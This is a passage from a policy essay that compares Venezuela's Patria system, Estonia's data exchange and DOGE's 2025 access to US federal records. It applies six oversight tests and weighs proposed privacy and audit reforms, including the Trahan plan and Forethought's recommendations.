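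Azpúrua runs a Venezuelan digital rights group and Puyosa works for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, and both are critics of the Venezuelan government. But some of their evidence is easy to check, such as the fact that the platform's web address is registered to the ruling party, not a state agency. Their evidence of punishment is thinner, because they do not say how many people lost benefits for failing to vote. They do describe the case of Marggie Orozco, a doctor. Members of her community council threatened to exclude her from benefits. Members of the council later reported her for a voice message criticizing the government, and she was sentenced to 30 years in prison.

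Anthony Daquin, an information security adviser at Venezuela's justice ministry, visited China in 2008 to study its identity cards and came to fear that a similar system would let the Venezuelan government control its citizens. According to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2018), Daquin said that intelligence agents detained and beat him when he raised this concern in 2009, and that he fled the country. The government did not comment on his account.

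The system also outlasted the president who introduced it. US forces removed Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, but Azpúrua and Puyosa found in March that it was still running under the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez.

### What to check

Software doesn't explain most of the difference between the two countries. Venezuela's leaders had brought the courts and the election authority under their control before they introduced the card, while Estonia had independent courts and was bound by European data protection law. Kyrgyzstan has built its own exchange on X-Road's software and has become more authoritarian anyway. But the comparison does suggest six questions that an outsider can try to answer with evidence:

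1. **Does the purpose need this access?** The Estonian town had to explain why it needed an address. A benefits office has no comparable reason to know whether someone voted. Look for documents that match named people to particular records and tasks.
2. **Are officials' uses logged?** Venezuela's system records a great deal about citizens, but this doesn't protect them. Look for records of what officials viewed, copied or changed.
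3. **Can an outsider audit them?** Check whether an auditor who asked for the logs received them.
4. **Can someone refuse?** Look for a refusal that held, and find out what happened to the person who refused.
5. **Can the step be undone?** Check how long it took to close the access, and whether anyone can account for the copies.
6. **Who controls the result?** Find out whether the agency with legal responsibility holds the data and decides how to use them, or whether a party, a company or a circle of advisers does.

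Estonia failed the first test over the 2,000 bank statements, so a single failed test doesn't show capture. The last four tests separate the two countries more clearly. An Estonian watchdog could investigate, a ministry could cut off the police, and no party ran the register.

### How DOGE does on these tests

The table applies the tests to DOGE's access at three agencies in 2025. The first and third tests depend heavily on the court rulings and audits. "Unknown" means the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

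| Test | Treasury payment systems | OPM | Social Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose needed the access | Unknown | Not met | Unknown |
| Logs covered officials' uses | Not met | Unknown | Not met |
| An outsider could audit them | Met | Met | Unknown |
| Someone could refuse | Not met | Unknown | Not met |
| Officials could undo the step | Unknown | Unknown | Not met |
| The agency controlled the result | Met | Unknown | Unknown |

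Some of these judgements are debatable. The Treasury logged activity on one DOGE employee's account but not what the other employee saw over colleagues' shoulders. The Treasury still passes the last test because the bureau continued to run the payment systems and GAO found no sign that the team had changed a payment. OPM passes the audit test because a judge obtained its emails and testimony, although her final ruling took 21 months. At both the Treasury and Social Security, senior officials who resisted DOGE's access left and the access went ahead. Social Security can't retrieve the files because it can't identify them, and nobody has established who holds them now.

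Nearly two years after the access began, half the answers are still unknown. The audit test was not met at the six agencies in GAO's September 2026 review, and without an audit, outsiders can't answer most of the other questions. They also know little about the interests of the people involved. GAO couldn't verify that all DOGE employees had completed the mandatory steps for avoiding conflicts of interest (Newhouse, 2026, *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE*).

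A failed test can point to unlawful access, carelessness or capture, and each needs its own evidence. A court finds access unlawful by comparing it with the law, as Judge Cote did with access at OPM. Logs and audits can show carelessness, as when a Treasury employee sent a file of payments with the password in the same email. Showing capture requires evidence that a particular group has gained lasting control and escaped the usual checks. Carelessness and lawbreaking do not establish this, because the team responsible may then leave. A careful team could also take control of an agency without breaking any law.

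The Social Security employee's agreement to help a political group with voter rolls is the closest DOGE parallel to Venezuela's red points, because it would have used a public job for a political purpose. But the agency has seen no evidence that its data reached the group, while Venezuela's ruling party openly collected voters' details at its kiosks.

### Would stronger privacy remedies have worked in 2025?

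A safeguard binds when the people it restrains can't ignore it or switch it off on their own. OPM's access rules did not bind its leaders in 2025. So for each proposed reform, we should ask who would have had to act for it to work, and whether the president or an agency head could have overruled or dismissed that person.

The Privacy Act's remedies are weak. The Act doesn't let courts stop an agency from sharing records, and since a 2012 Supreme Court decision, people can recover damages only for proven financial loss.

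The *Privacy Act Modernization Act of 2025*, a bill from Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats, would add compensation for non-financial harm, punitive damages and higher penalties. The Senate referred it to a committee in March 2025, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before 3 January 2027. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), a plan from the office of Democratic Congresswoman Lori Trahan, goes further. It proposes letting courts halt unlawful uses of data, order the deletion of copies, and require agencies to delete AI models built from improperly obtained data. The plan is not yet a bill, but her office hopes it will start a bipartisan debate that continues in the Congress that convenes in January 2027.

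Of these changes, the power to halt unlawful uses would probably have made the most difference in 2025. Plaintiffs would not have had to show that an access grant was a "final agency action", which they failed to do in the Treasury case. The judge could have moved directly to considering whether the staff needed the records. But Congress can't remove the constitutional requirement of a concrete injury, so the Fourth Circuit might still have rejected the cases it heard. The Supreme Court could also have suspended an early order, as it did in the Social Security case.

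Higher penalties would have done less. The Justice Department decides whom to prosecute, and the president can pardon those people, as Trahan's office concedes. The government pays the damages. If a court awarded $1,000 to each of two million federal workers, taxpayers would pay $2 billion, while the officials responsible might pay nothing.

### Auditors whom agencies can't ignore

GAO has a legal right to agency records, but several agencies withheld them. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's general counsel told GAO it lacked authority to conduct an audit requested by the senior minority member of a congressional committee. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said GAO's questions showed "a fundamental lack of understanding of federal executive personnel management", according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026). Three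 agencies cited lawsuits or the nature of the information. GAO replied that none of this affected its right to the records, and that it had routinely obtained similar information from them before.

The minority-member argument is weak because GAO can also start audits on its own initiative. GAO can sue for records, but a judge dismissed its best-known suit, against Vice President Dick Cheney, in 2002. A lawsuit could also last longer than the access GAO was trying to investigate.

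Trahan's office proposes that agencies automatically send logs from their high-risk systems to an office in Congress, which could be part of GAO or a new body. Its investigators would also get read-only accounts in the systems they were examining. With these powers, investigators in 2025 would not have had to wait for answers from agency lawyers. An alert about outgoing data might have revealed Social Security's unapproved file sharing in March 2025, months before the agency discovered it. But logs would not have recorded the "over the shoulder" viewing at the Treasury.

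The plan calls this logging technically straightforward, which seems optimistic. A 2021 White House rule already requires agencies to keep many security logs, but some agency systems are decades old. Estonia's tracker has reached only 22 databases in about nine years. Logs from so many sensitive systems would also attract hackers, and a hostile Congress could use them to harass officials. Strict rules on who could read the logs would reduce that risk but not remove it.

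Inspectors general would have been a weaker safeguard. Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the required notice to Congress. In June 2025 he also replaced the Education Department's acting inspector general, who had told Congress that officials were unreasonably denying or delaying her requests for information, according to Trahan's office. A longer notice period would not have helped, because Trump ignored the existing one. After the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on dismissals, courts might strike down a law that lets a president remove inspectors general only for misconduct.

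This is a good reason to put more auditors in Congress, where a president can't dismiss them as easily. But these auditors can only investigate and report, because the Constitution doesn't let Congress run executive agencies. And if the majority in Congress supports what an agency is doing, the majority may choose not to act on the auditors' findings.

### Limiting access by purpose

Under another part of Trahan's plan, officials would apply for access by purpose instead of by database. Each purpose would correspond to a task set by law and open only the records needed for that task. The software would log who received access and why, and end that access when the legal authority for the task expired. The plan would also abolish the need-to-know exception and stop agencies from relying on an executive order alone to authorize a use of personal data.

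The last rule could have constrained DOGE in 2025, because DOGE's mandate came from executive orders. Agencies might still have cited general laws on fraud or computer security, but they would have had to match each person's access to a specific task, which OPM never did for the 20 people it gave access.

The software alone would not have stopped a determined agency head. Whoever administers such a system can create a new purpose or approve an unsuitable person. DOGE staff received administrative access to several OPM systems. The Estonian police lost access because the justice ministry had the authority to decide and another body operated the register. A US version would need a similar separation, such as a rule that an office outside the agency must approve new purposes.

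### Human review and several suppliers

Human review could have protected some of the foreign students whose records immigration officials terminated in spring 2025. At half an hour each, checking the 734 cases that one official handled in a day would have taken about 370 hours, or two working days for 23 people. The White House budget office's rules on human oversight of AI wouldn't have required these checks, because the rules had not yet taken full effect and probably don't cover simple name searches. Human review would not have prevented DOGE's access to records, since officials granted that access themselves.

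Forethought recommends buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This protects well against a hidden flaw or an overbearing company, and agencies are already supposed to avoid vendor lock-in under the White House's purchasing rules. But it would not have stopped DOGE teams from entering government databases in 2025, because they used government accounts.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed protections. It argues that they are still worth having, partly because some leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. That argument also applies to safeguards that would not have held in 2025. If a president has to break a rule openly, courts and voters can object to the violation.

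### What the safeguards cost

These harms have occurred in Estonia, where the Financial Intelligence Unit has had much more trouble tracing money since it lost access to the enforcement register. Its head, Matis Mäeker, gave the example of criminals who defraud a Finnish association of €700,000 and send the money to an Estonian bank. The unit would have to tell Finland that it couldn't say where the money had gone, according to Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026). Mäeker has a reason to stress the harm, because the unit wants its powers back. But even a few days' delay can let a fraudster empty an account. Parliament could restore access for this kind of case and set clear limits on who may see a full statement.

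Purpose limits would have similar drawbacks in the United States. They would hamper broad searches for new kinds of fraud, and a president might have to wait for Congress before using data the government already holds for a new purpose. Abolishing the need-to-know exception would also affect thousands of ordinary tasks, so Congress would have to write replacement rules for them first. Those rules could allow urgent access for up to 30 days without prior approval, as long as an outside auditor received the logs immediately.

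Some reforms could make government faster. Trahan's office argues that the Privacy Act applies much the same rules to a personnel database as to an investigative system, which makes harmless uses of data needlessly difficult and distracts watchdogs from dangerous ones. Its plan would relax the requirements for low-risk uses and tighten them for high-risk ones. This would work only if agencies classified each use honestly, and they would have an obvious reason to call a risky use safe. The plan would therefore let people affected by a classification petition the new office for a legal opinion, but the agency would not have to follow it.
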